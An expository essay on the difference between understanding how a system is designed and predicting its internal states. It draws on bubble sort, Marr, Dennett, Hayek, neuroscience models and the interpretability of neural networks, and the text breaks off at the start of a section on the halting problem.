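# Understanding how a system is organised versus predicting its internal states

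## What design and state mean, and what knowing each lets you do

A person can know how a machine, a brain or a computer program is organised without knowing what any one part of it is doing at a given moment. Conversely, a simulation can produce every internal value of a system whose workings nobody understands. Neuroscientists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how these two kinds of knowledge are related. The question now matters in practice to people who study artificial neural networks, because they have to decide what they need to know about an AI system before relying on it.

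A small sorting program shows the difference between design and state. Bubble sort works through a list from left to right, compares each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if the left one is larger. It repeats this until the list is in order. If the list is 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, then in the first pass the 4 swaps with the 1 and stops at the 5, and the 5 moves past the 2 and the 3, which gives 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. In the second pass the 4 moves past the 2 and the 3, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

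Now suppose someone knows the rule, and knows that the list holds the numbers 1 to 5, but has not seen it. Five numbers have 120 possible orders, so this person cannot say what the whole list looks like after pass one, but they can say that the 5 is at the end. After pass two the 4 and the 5 are in place, and after pass *k* the *k* largest numbers are in their final places, whatever the starting order. A statement like this, which holds whatever state the system is in, is an *invariant*.

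The proof on a University of Virginia course page applies to any list. It concerns the largest number not yet in the finished stretch at the end. No number before it is larger, so no swap can move it left. Every number between it and the finished stretch is smaller, so once the program reaches it, it moves one place right at each comparison until it meets the finished stretch. Each pass therefore adds at least one number to that stretch, so a list of *n* numbers needs at most *n* − 1 passes.

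The invariant leaves 24 possible orders after one pass (any order of 1 to 4, then the 5), 6 after two passes, 2 after three and only one after four. Someone who knows only the rule can therefore say little about which number is in second place early on, but can identify it with certainty by the end.

The list's current order, together with the program's place in it, is the program's *internal state*: the values of all its changing quantities at one moment. What the person who has not seen the list possesses is a *design-level explanation*, an account of a system's parts, what each does and how they work together, which holds across many states. (The economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase for something close to this was "explanation of the principle".)

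### The state equation

The same separation applies to anything that changes step by step:

next state = *F*(current state, input; parameters)

Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)*, write this as *s*(*t*) = *f*(*s*(*t*−1), *x*(*t*); *θ*), a form they take from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Here *s* is the state, *x*(*t*) is the outside input at time *t*, and *θ* is the parameters, numbers that stay the same from step to step. Astrom (2006), writing on control engineering, defines the state as the variables that characterise a system's motion completely for the purpose of predicting its future motion. The state of the planets is their present positions and velocities, because once these are known, knowing their past motion doesn't improve the prediction.

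There are then four separate things a person may know or not know: the form of *F*, the parameters, the starting state and the inputs. Bubble sort hides some of this, because it has no parameters to speak of and receives nothing after the starting list. A weight on a spring, which is one of Astrom's examples, has all four. Its equation is

*ma* + *c*(*v*) + *kq* = *u*

where *q* is the weight's distance from its resting place, *v* its velocity, *a* its acceleration, *m* its mass, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *c* the friction and *u* any push from outside. The form of the equation is enough to establish that the spring pulls a displaced weight back towards its resting place. To work out how fast it returns, one needs the mass, the stiffness and the friction. And to say where the weight will be at noon, one also needs to know where it started, how fast it was moving then, and every push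 in between.

Sometimes the form alone is enough to determine an exact number. Astrom describes integral control, in which a controller, such as a car's cruise control, keeps a running total of the gap between the target speed and the actual speed, and sets the throttle in proportion to that total. If the car settles at a constant speed, that speed must be the target, because any remaining gap would keep changing the total and therefore the throttle. This conclusion doesn't depend on the car's mass or the strength of its engine. But the speed may never settle and instead swing back and forth indefinitely, and an engineer needs the parameters to rule that out.

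### Running every step, or skipping them

If you know all four things, the obvious way to find a later state is *simulation*, which means running every step. A *shortcut* finds that state without running them.

Chung, Claesson and colleagues (2009), in *Descent polynomials for permutations with bounded drop size*, give a shortcut for finding the number of passes that bubble sort needs, which is the furthest that any number sits to the right of its final place. In 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the 2 is in fourth place and the 3 is in fifth, each two places too far right, so the list needs two passes. They also give the number of orders of *n* numbers that bubble sort can sort within *k* passes, which is *k*!(*k*+1)^(*n*−*k*). For five numbers and two passes, this is 2 × 27 = 54 of the 120 possible orders. Someone who has not seen the list and thinks every order equally likely can therefore put the chance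 that two passes are enough at 45 percent.

You can also find the whole list with a shortcut that starts by counting, for each number, the larger numbers to its left. In 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 the counts for the numbers 1 to 5 are 1, 2, 2, 0, 0. Each pass moves exactly one larger number from the left to the right of every number whose count is above zero, so each of those counts falls by one. After pass one the counts are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the only order with those counts is 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. To find the state after pass *k*, you can subtract *k* from each count, stopping at zero, and rebuild the list from the result.

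This shortcut comes from thinking about what a pass does, so here design knowledge improves state prediction, but the shortcut still requires the starting list. Understanding the rule, however well, can't make up for not having seen that list, whereas someone who has the list but lacks the shortcut can always run the program and wait. These two sorts of ignorance seem worth distinguishing, because people tend to call a system "unpredictable" in both cases.

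Simulation is also limited, because each run covers only one case. A person could run bubble sort on all 120 orders of the numbers 1 to 5, see that the 5 is at the end after the first pass every time, and still not know why, or whether the largest number would also end up last in lists of six.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

The neuroscientist David Marr divided design knowledge more finely. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his 1982 book on vision, he argued that a complete understanding of an information-processing device covers three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds because shoppers' expectations of a bill define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as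 paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The *algorithmic* level covers how the device represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The *implementation* level covers the physical machinery, which can be wheels or transistors. Marr considered the levels only loosely coupled, because many algorithms can perform the same computation and many machines can run the same algorithm. He put the most weight on the computational level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

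All three of Marr's levels describe what stays the same from one run to the next, so none of them is the internal state, but they differ in how much they reveal about it. "Put the numbers in ascending order" is a computational-level description of bubble sort, and it determines only the final list. Other sorting methods reach the same list through different intermediate ones, so only someone who knows the algorithm can say that the 5 gets to its place first. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, make a related complaint about psychologists who stop at the computational level. They cite a study in which people learned to diagnose virtual patients by asking about symptoms. Three different kinds of model all reproduced the key features of the behaviour once the modellers had added suitable assumptions about memory, noise or bias to each, so a good match to behaviour did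 not show which procedure people used.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The *physical stance* uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Its predictions rest on "the actual state of the particular system" (Dennett, in Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*). The *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, one might predict that a chess computer will not take your knight, because it knows that doing so would lose it a rook. The design stance covers only designed behaviour.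 Dennett notes that one has to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock does when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium.

Dennett's design stance can require much less knowledge than a design-level explanation. The owner of the alarm clock may know what it is for but nothing about what is inside, and can then predict that it will ring but not the position of any gear. Dennett also allows more detailed versions of the stance, down to a description of the gears that leaves out their material. At that level, the stance does rely on an account of the parts and how they work together.

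### Weights, activations, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of many small units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −4 and the constant 1, and its function replaces any negative total with zero. The inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The inputs 1 and 2 give 2 − 8 + 1 = −5, which becomes 0. The outputs 3 and 0 are *activations*, numbers the network computes for a particular input. The weights were the same both times. *Architecture Design*, a section of the *Deep Learning* textbook, gives the formula for a whole layer, *h* = *g*(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*), where *W* holds the layer's weights, *b* its constants and *g* the simple function. The next layer takes *h* as its input.

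Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network does better on a large set of examples. O'Reilly's *Foundations of Neural Networks and Deep Learning* therefore treats the weights as a network's main long-term store of information. After training, they stay fixed while the network runs.

A single activation is often hard to interpret, so researchers look for *features*, patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, such as the text being in French. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations for one input are a thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is often a direction in that space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation.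 A hypothetical circuit might detect an opening bracket, carry that fact forward through the sentence, and make a closing bracket more likely later. Finding a circuit helps explain the network's design, whereas recording activations gives its internal states.

In the state equation, the layout of the network gives the form of *F*, the weights are the parameters, the text or image is the input, and the activations are the state. Anyone who has downloaded a network with its weights can therefore compute every activation for any input. This simulation predicts the state about as completely as is ever possible, but the person running it may have no idea how the network arrives at its answers.

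### Three things called architecture

People sometimes say that "we know the architecture" of a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. They could mean any of three things, and whether they are right depends on which one they mean.

In machine learning, the *network architecture* is the number of layers, the size of each, and how they connect, all of which engineers fix before training.

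Cognitive scientists use "architecture" to mean the fixed machinery of the mind. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, distinguishes the mind's fixed capacities, its "functional architecture", from the representations and algorithms it uses on specific occasions. Under his proposed test, a process is not part of the architecture if a person's goals, beliefs or knowledge can alter how it works. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, take the idea from computer hardware. The same processor and memory can keep an inventory or play a game, depending on the program. Similarly, a person's behaviour depends on their goals, task and knowledge as well as on the fixed machinery. They observe that an architecture is fairly easy to understand once it has been described, but that its effects on behaviour are hard to see because behaviour also depends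 on the programs it runs.

"Architecture" can also mean the organisation of the *learned algorithm*, the procedure that a network carries out after training. Someone who knows the architecture in this sense knows what each part of the trained network does and how the parts combine to produce an answer.

"We know the architecture" is true of a language model's layout, which its developers chose and which outsiders can also read where a company publishes the model with its weights. The claim is largely false of the learned algorithm. The remark by Newell and colleagues about programs also applies here, with the weights roughly in the place of the program, except that nobody wrote the weights. Developers also know what the training rewarded and the training recipe, which the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording regard as the best place to look for understanding. But this is knowledge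 of what the network is for, not of the algorithm it learned. The forum post *Making the “stance” explicit* discusses the remark that GPT, OpenAI's language model, is "just a text predictor". The remark correctly describes what its developers built GPT to do, but "just" implies that no other explanation of its behaviour is worth looking for, and nothing about the training task supports that.

The layout can't fill the gap either. A network has the same layout before training, when its weights are random and its output is gibberish, as it has afterwards, when it can translate a paragraph from French. Only the weights changed, so any explanation of the translation has to include them.

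## Philosophical arguments about explaining a system without predicting it

An influential theory of explanation implies that people can rarely explain an event they could not have predicted. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and initial conditions, and whose conclusion describes the event. In one of their examples, somebody puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury dips before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the level drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands considerably more than the glass, and the level rises.

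Anyone who had those premises in advance could have predicted that the mercury would dip. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ only in whether the argument is given before or after the event. They considered an explanation incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

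Hempel and Oppenheim's claim only excludes explaining a characteristic that one could not have predicted. Even if the claim is right, someone can explain how a system behaves without being able to predict its internal state. The thermometer account, for example, predicts a dip and then a rise, but not the depth of the dip in millimetres, let alone the position of any atom. Hempel and Oppenheim were explicit that explaining an event means explaining some characteristic of it, not everything about the object involved. They also counted deriving one law from another as an explanation, even though the conclusion of such a derivation is not an event.

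The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that we can explain some events we could not have predicted, using evolution as his example. The theory of natural selection explains survival by fitness, which depends on how well an organism is suited to its environment. After a species dies out, a biologist may be able to explain that the climate changed and its food disappeared, but nobody could have predicted the extinction without predicting the climate. The biologist Ernst Mayr endorsed the argument in 1961.

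A defender of Hempel can fairly reply that the change of climate is one of the starting conditions, and that someone who had known about it in time could have predicted the extinction. The case shows that biologists lack data in advance, not that explanation and prediction have different forms. Another of Scriven's examples, paresis, is harder to answer. This brain disease develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. We explain a man's paresis by his syphilis, yet a doctor who knew about the syphilis should have predicted that he would not develop paresis. One can insist that the explanation is incomplete until somebody finds out what distinguishes the patients who develop the disease, but then many ordinary medical explanations are incomplete too.

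Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, argues that evolutionary theory is better at prediction than Scriven supposed, citing successful predictions about parallel changes in the bacterium *E. coli* and about the origin of complex cells when one kind of cell came to live inside another. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, thinks that philosophers went too far in separating explanation from prediction, though she does not want to revive Hempel's claim. She proposes that an explanation is a mental tool that helps people make new predictions. This looser connection fits the evolutionary case well. Someone who understands selection will expect resistant bacteria in a hospital that relies on a single antibiotic, but can't say which patient will have them first.

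### Hayek on patterns and particular events

Friedrich Hayek made the difference between those two sorts of prediction central to his account of science. He developed it in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology, and in the essays "Degrees of Explanation" (1955) and "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964). According to *Lesser degrees of explanation* (Scheall, 2015), Hayek thought of explanation and prediction as two sides of the same coin. But he held that both come in degrees, and that in some sciences the degree will always be low.

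In what Hayek called complex phenomena, many connected elements produce an order whose general features recur whatever the particular values of the elements. Scientists who study such an order can give an *explanation of the principle*, which yields *pattern predictions* of its general features but not of particular events. Hayek's favourite illustration was Darwin's theory, which he valued highly although nobody can ever fill in the details of the pattern it describes.

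He compared such theories to equations with the numbers left out. Suppose that at a price *p* shoppers want *a* − *bp* loaves of bread and bakers offer *c* + *dp*, where *b* and *d* are positive. The two amounts are equal when

*p* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*)

Someone who knows none of the four numbers cannot say what the price will be, but can still say that it will rise if shoppers want more bread at every price, because that raises *a*. Economists have written similar equations for whole economies. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) recalled that Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of this approach, thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could collect all the numbers.

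In some sciences, statistics can replace missing details. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas from averages, without tracking individual molecules. Hayek borrowed a distinction from the scientist Warren Weaver to argue that this works only for "unorganized complexity". In a market, the outcome depends on how the individual elements are connected as well as on how common each kind is, so predicting a particular price requires information about each element. The difficulty he describes is collecting those facts, which is a separate problem from chaos, in which small errors about the starting state grow until a forecast is useless.

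Scheall calls this obstacle the *data problem* and argues that Hayek's work also implies a second one, the *theory problem*, which Hayek never spelled out. In the example of the weight on a spring, someone who has the right equation but no measurements has a data problem, while someone who has never heard of friction has a theory problem and will predict that the weight swings for ever, however exactly they measure the mass and the stiffness. In the state equation, the theory problem is a gap in the form of *F*, while the data problem concerns the parameters, the starting state and the inputs.

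Scheall puts predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A statement that excludes nothing scores 0, and one that excludes all but one possible event scores 1. A complete theory without data scores in between, and its score rises as data come in. A theory that leaves out one of the relevant quantities yields only part of the pattern, and one that leaves out enough of them yields nothing. There is no general answer to whether a complete theory without data excludes more than a partial theory with all its data, so it is risky to rank understanding above measurement, or the reverse, without looking at the particular system.

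### Can a mind explain itself?

In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek also argued that no amount of data would let a mind fully explain itself. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A mind is an apparatus of classification. It sorts nerve impulses into kinds.
2. To explain something is to build a model of it with this apparatus.
3. An apparatus of classification must have a more complex structure than the objects it classifies.
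4. A complete explanation of the mind would have to cover the apparatus itself.
5. Nothing is more complex than itself.

The conclusion of the argument is that no mind can completely explain itself. Gorazda (2013), in *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego* ("Limits of scientific explanation"), reconstructs the argument in much the same way. He broadly approves of it but stresses that it rests on very strong assumptions.

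The fifth premise is trivial and the fourth is close to a definition of "complete". The first two are substantial claims about psychology. Hayek thought that the connections through which impulses travel between neurons give a sensation its quality and build up an imperfect model of the world. A person could accept this account of perception and still doubt that explaining something, which people often do with diagrams and equations on paper, is the same kind of activity.

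The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is false on an ordinary reading. A bathroom scale classifies people by weight and is much simpler than a person. The premise is plausible only if "classify" means telling apart every possible condition of the object. If an object has *n* properties that can each be present or absent, it has 2^*n* possible conditions, and a device that responds differently to each needs at least 2^*n* states of its own. For twenty properties, that is more than a million. Even then, the device needs more states than the object only if it must also perform some other function.

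A slightly different version of the argument does seem sound. A memory chip with a billion cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has 2^1,000,000,000 possible states. A corner of the chip with a million cells has only 2^1,000,000, so no code can let that corner record every state the whole chip could be in. A brain faces the same difficulty in keeping a full and current record of its whole state in one of its parts.

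The chip can, however, store a description of its own design. An engineer can describe one cell, say that it repeats in a grid, and explain how the wiring selects a row and a column, all in a few pages that a million cells can easily store. So the argument rules out a complete account of one's own state, but not knowledge of one's own organisation. Hayek can hardly have thought otherwise, since *The Sensory Order* tries to explain the principle on which minds work. His later measure of complexity also supports this distinction. In 1964 he measured complexity by the smallest number of distinct variables that a model needs to reproduce a structure's characteristic pattern, and by that measure adding more identical cells to the chip need not make it more complex.

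The chip has a short description because its cells are all alike, but a brain may not have one. If a person's memories are stored in the strengths of billions of particular connections, that person may be as unable to list all those strengths as to describe their brain's current state. The strengths would be parameters in the state equation. An account of how connections change with experience could still be short.

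The argument also applies only to a mind working alone. It does not rule out a group of scientists with large computers recording far more about one brain than its owner could hold in mind.

### Fire, gears and useful circuits

Even if nothing rules out understanding how a system is organised, the organisation may still be too complex to learn. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for optimism about understanding intelligence by comparing it with fire. No two logs burn alike, and we may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float off. People still learned what fire is and why it happens, and can start it when they want, though an ancient philosopher might have concluded from its unpredictability that nobody would ever understand it. The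 supplement argues that there was always a clue that fire could be understood, because it burned in many places and in similar ways each time, and something that keeps recurring probably has a common cause.

The same text uses a car's differential to show how an explanation can be precise about some things and irrelevant to others. A differential is a set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds, as they must in a bend. In an ordinary one, the average of the two wheel speeds equals the speed of the casing that carries the gears. If the casing turns 100 times a minute and the inner wheel 90 times, the outer wheel turns 110 times. A mechanic can use this rule without knowing anything about the atoms in the steel. The rule fails when worn teeth slip. An atom-by-atom simulation would predict the slipping, but the mechanic can tell in advance that the rule doesn't cover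 worn teeth.

The supplement gives two pieces of evidence that there is such a rule for a mind: some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word many times, and your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain. These facts show that people behave regularly, but not that the cause is simple, because very complicated machinery can also produce regular behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in large language models. They say it isn't clear that a short and complete description of such a model could exist, since the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand different places. They contrast this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote the code by hand, so one can look up what each piece does.

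Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, is similarly optimistic, but for a different reason. He expects that brains do some useful things in ways that are practically impossible to understand. Yet he thinks that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and write code that does the same. He argues that brains help animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit's output is useful, those regularities should explain why, and the useful part of the relation between input and output can't be very complicated, even if the circuit works in a strange way. For example, neuroscientists have struggled for decades to understand a small circuit that drives a crab's stomach, but it only produces a rhythm, which Byrnes says he could program in one line.

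Artificial ears are perhaps the best evidence for this. The economist Robin Hanson, who makes a similar argument in *Signal Processors Decouple*, notes that 200,000 people were using them. The devices do not reproduce the physics of a living ear, and someone with one artificial ear and one living ear could probably hear the difference, but they are good enough for most practical purposes.

Byrnes's premise that a useful relation must be fairly simple is open to question. Knowing English vocabulary is useful, but no short rule would let someone work out all the words. Byrnes answers by separating the brain's learning algorithms from what it has learned. He makes his claim most confidently about the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less confident about inborn instincts. Evolution could have kept an instinct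 because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in only 499, which would leave no tidy account of its purpose. He even expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to discover than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system.

Someone who accepts Byrnes's argument can expect to understand how a brain learns while knowing little about what a particular adult has learned. Code that does the same job as a circuit may also use different steps, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list in different ways. The argument therefore gives reason to hope for understanding at Marr's computational level, which covers what a system does and why, but much less reason to expect knowledge of the algorithm the brain actually uses or of its internal states.

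### Prediction without understanding

In a philosophical dialogue about how to study an unfamiliar alien computer, one speaker describes the converse case, predicting a system without understanding it. You could simulate a pocket calculator's physics in great detail and correctly predict what happens when someone presses a key or cuts a wire, without understanding addition. The speaker concedes that you would need some arithmetic to write the simulator, but you would not need to know that the calculator was doing any. The simulation would give the right display for 7 + 5, but the person running it would not know why a calculator made of different parts shows the same result, or what to expect from an abacus.

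The dialogue's main example is a hash table, a common way of storing data so that a program can find an item quickly. The program uses a scrambling formula to decide where in memory each item goes. Some programming languages change the formula's starting number every time a program runs, so the same data end up in different places. Without that number, even someone who understands hash tables perfectly can't say where an item will be. A recording of the memory's contents would show where everything is, but a person who had one might still not know that the data are stored in a hash table.

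The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives two examples from astronomy. For about a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of planets with epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, without understanding why planets move as they do. More recently, researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' movements but had not learned the laws that govern them.

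The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks parts of neuroscience are moving in this direction. Her 2020 paper, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, compares three generations of models that relate neurons' firing to what an animal sees or how it intends to move. She takes her standard for understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

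Some of her models are decoders, programs that read an intended arm movement from the motor cortex, for example to steer a robotic limb. The earliest, from 1986, assumes that each neuron fires most strongly for one preferred direction, and less and less as the movement turns away from it. It takes an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, scales it by the neuron's firing rate and adds the arrows together:

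**v** = *r*₁**d**₁ + *r*₂**d**₂ + … + *r*ₙ**d**ₙ

where **d** is a neuron's preferred direction and *r* its firing rate. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as strongly as one that prefers "left", the sum points down and about 18 degrees to the left. Anyone can see roughly what this model will predict. But its assumptions about how firing rates vary and how evenly the preferred directions spread are false. The second generation uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a simple proportional relation between firing and movement but smooths out noise by combining each new reading with an expectation of where the movement is going. The third uses recurrent neural networks, which contain feedback loops. They let users reach their targets faster, but nobody can say in words how the recorded firing determines the predicted movement.

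Models of vision have changed in the same way. The first ones added up the light in some parts of a neuron's field of view, subtracted the light in others, and turned the total into a firing rate. They worked fairly well for dots and bars but not for photographs. The second generation added interactions between neurons but still did poorly on natural scenes. Then researchers trained convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, on retinal cells' responses to 25 minutes of moving images. A network trained only on responses to flickering visual noise predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models trained that way could not do. Other networks outperformed the best second-generation models of the primary visual cortex.

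Chirimuuta concludes that such models are either very intelligible or accurate, but not both. She expects this trade-off to last even if researchers get much better at examining networks. The function that a trained network computes would still have far more terms than the old equations if someone wrote it out, and a scientist could not see at a glance what changing one term would do. In her words, these networks "tell you what is to be expected, but not why". She limits the claim to models that represent what neurons compute, not how they are built, and expects the trade-off mainly where scientists want predictions that hold outside simplified laboratory conditions.

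### Replies to the trade-off

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner reply that Chirimuuta confuses understanding a model with using the model to understand the brain, and that neuroscientists want the second. Crook and Kästner imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two numbers, and understands his model perfectly. Alice has a model with all five factors, but she drops one, multiplies the others by 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner credit her with a better understanding of the system.

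This example doesn't settle much, because it uses accurate prediction as the measure of understanding, and whether accuracy amounts to understanding is the point in dispute. But it does bring out an awkward feature of Chirimuuta's position, which is that the models she calls intelligible are, by her own account, false. She accepts this and argues that understanding a system doesn't require true beliefs about it, since a true description of a brain might be as baffling as the brain. But a person who can calculate quickly with a false model may understand the model and still be mistaken about the brain.

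Crook and Kästner give a better example from research on working memory. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory over a delay, some with a mechanism that briefly changes the strength of connections and some without. Both kinds coped with distractions. The performance of the networks with the mechanism declined more gradually when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned how a design feature affects behaviour without working out everything the networks were doing. They could not have learned this by studying a single accurate network.

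*Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether accuracy requires such large models. The team built a network with 60 million parameters that predicts how neurons in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, respond to images in macaque monkeys. They then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the small models let the team examine inner workings that they could not examine before. Nobody can grasp 12,000 numbers at once, so the old equations remain easier to understand by Chirimuuta's standard. But the size of an accurate network is evidently a poor guide to how complicated the neuron's behaviour is, and accurate models may be much easier to understand than her examples suggest.

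Other philosophers hold that deep networks can already explain the brain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a system becomes intelligible when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors that cause it. They require a model to be abstract but detailed enough to run, and scientists to match it to a brain by the same principles they use to match one animal's brain to another's. The second requirement seems reasonable, because neuroscientists don't expect every neuron in one monkey to have an exact counterpart in another, and it would be odd to demand a closer match from a model.

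For Cao and Yamins, the relevant factors include the goals and constraints that shaped the system during evolution and development. In an artificial network, these correspond to the training task, layout and learning rule, all of which the researchers chose. A scientist may therefore explain why a visual system has a certain kind of neuron by showing that networks trained to recognise objects develop them too, without knowing the algorithm either uses. This is a real explanation, but it answers a different question from Chirimuuta's. The networks she discusses were only tools for fitting a curve between images and firing rates, and she says that nobody meant their parts to correspond to parts of the brain.

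Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think that much of the disagreement has this character, and that the question in their title is not specific enough to answer. (DNN stands for deep neural network.) Scientists first need to specify what they want to explain and which features of the model they attribute to the brain. For example, they can claim that a network's layers follow the same order as the brain's visual areas without claiming that brains learn the way networks do. Colaço and colleagues also point out that scientists may struggle to understand the model itself, or to understand how its activations relate to the firing of neurons. Better tools for examining networks would help with the first problem but might do little for the second.

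### Is an explanation that predicts no states empty?

Hayek argued that an explanation which never predicts a particular state can still be tested, and so is not empty, because the pattern it predicts may fail to appear. For example, he blamed unemployment on wages and prices that were out of line with supply and demand. He admitted that this theory could not put a figure on expected wages, but said it could be proved false, for instance if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow.

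This is correct as a point of logic, because on Scheall's scale a pattern prediction excludes some of the possibilities and a state prediction excludes all but one. The rule that bubble sort puts the largest number last after one pass excludes 96 of the 120 possible orders of five numbers, and a single list with a different number last would refute it. But some patterns exclude far more than others. "The list will become more orderly" is also a pattern, but only a very unusual program would violate it.

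Passing such a test also gives an explanation only limited support, because rival explanations can predict the same pattern. Another sorting method finds the largest unsorted number and swaps it with the one in the last unsorted place. Like bubble sort, it puts the largest number last after one pass, the two largest last after two, and so on. Starting from 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, this method gives 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 after the first pass, while bubble sort gives 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. An observer who checks only the pattern cannot tell which program is running, but one who looks at the whole list once can. So even someone who cares only about the design has a reason to sometimes want predictions of particular states.

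The theory problem also weakens refutations. If wages rose and unemployment did not, a defender of Hayek could say that productivity had risen too, and that the theory did not cover that case. Hayek conceded that complexity makes it harder to test explanations and eliminate bad ones. He also conceded that economists could not test his own theory of unemployment statistically, because nobody can measure how far actual prices are from the ones that would balance supply and demand. He still called it the correct explanation and dismissed a rival theory as false, though he admitted that the rival had more quantitative evidence behind it. Hayek could describe an observation that would count against his theory, so it was not empty, but he was far from having shown that it was true.

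## Mathematical limits on predicting the state of a system with known rules

Hayek's theories predicted only patterns because nobody could collect the facts about every buyer and seller. But a system can be unpredictable even if it has one variable, one short rule and no outside input. The standard example is the *logistic map*, which takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and replaces it at each step:

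*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.9943. Starting from 0.31, it gives similar values: 0.8556, 0.4942 and 0.9999. After seven steps, though, the first sequence has reached 0.87 and the second 0.03.

Writing *x* as sin²(π*θ*), with *θ* between 0 and 1, shows why. The rule then doubles *θ* and drops any whole number in front of the decimal point, so each step doubles an error in *θ*. An error in *x* grows almost fourfold near 0 and 1 and shrinks near 0.5, but on average it also doubles. Since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, an uncertainty of 10^−10 grows to nearly the whole range after about 33 steps, and the prediction then excludes almost nothing. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

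The change of variable also gives a shortcut for finding the state after *n* steps, which is to multiply *θ* by 2^*n*, drop the whole-number part and convert back to *x*. But this also multiplies any error in *θ* by 2^*n*, so the shortcut doesn't help someone with a rough measurement, just as the shortcut for bubble sort didn't help someone who hadn't seen the list.

The long-run statistics can still be calculated exactly. From a typical starting point, the doubling spreads *θ* evenly between 0 and 1. Converting back to *x* gives the density 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))), so the sequence spends a fraction (2/π) arcsin √*c* of its time below a value *c*. For *c* = 0.25, this fraction is one third, because the arcsine of 0.5 is π/6. The sequence spends another third between 0.25 and 0.75, and the last third above 0.75.

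These shares are stable. A number lands below 0.25 only if the previous one was below about 0.067 or above about 0.933. According to the formula, the sequence spends one sixth of its time in each of those ranges, which adds up to the same one third that it spends below 0.25. Some starting points do not produce these shares, such as 0.75, which the rule sends to itself, but a number picked at random has zero chance of being one of them.

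So someone who knows the rule but has only a rough measurement can't predict whether the thousandth number will be below 0.25. They can still put the chance at one in three, so a pattern prediction can be an exact number.

### What no program can decide

A different limit applies even to someone who knows the starting state exactly. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

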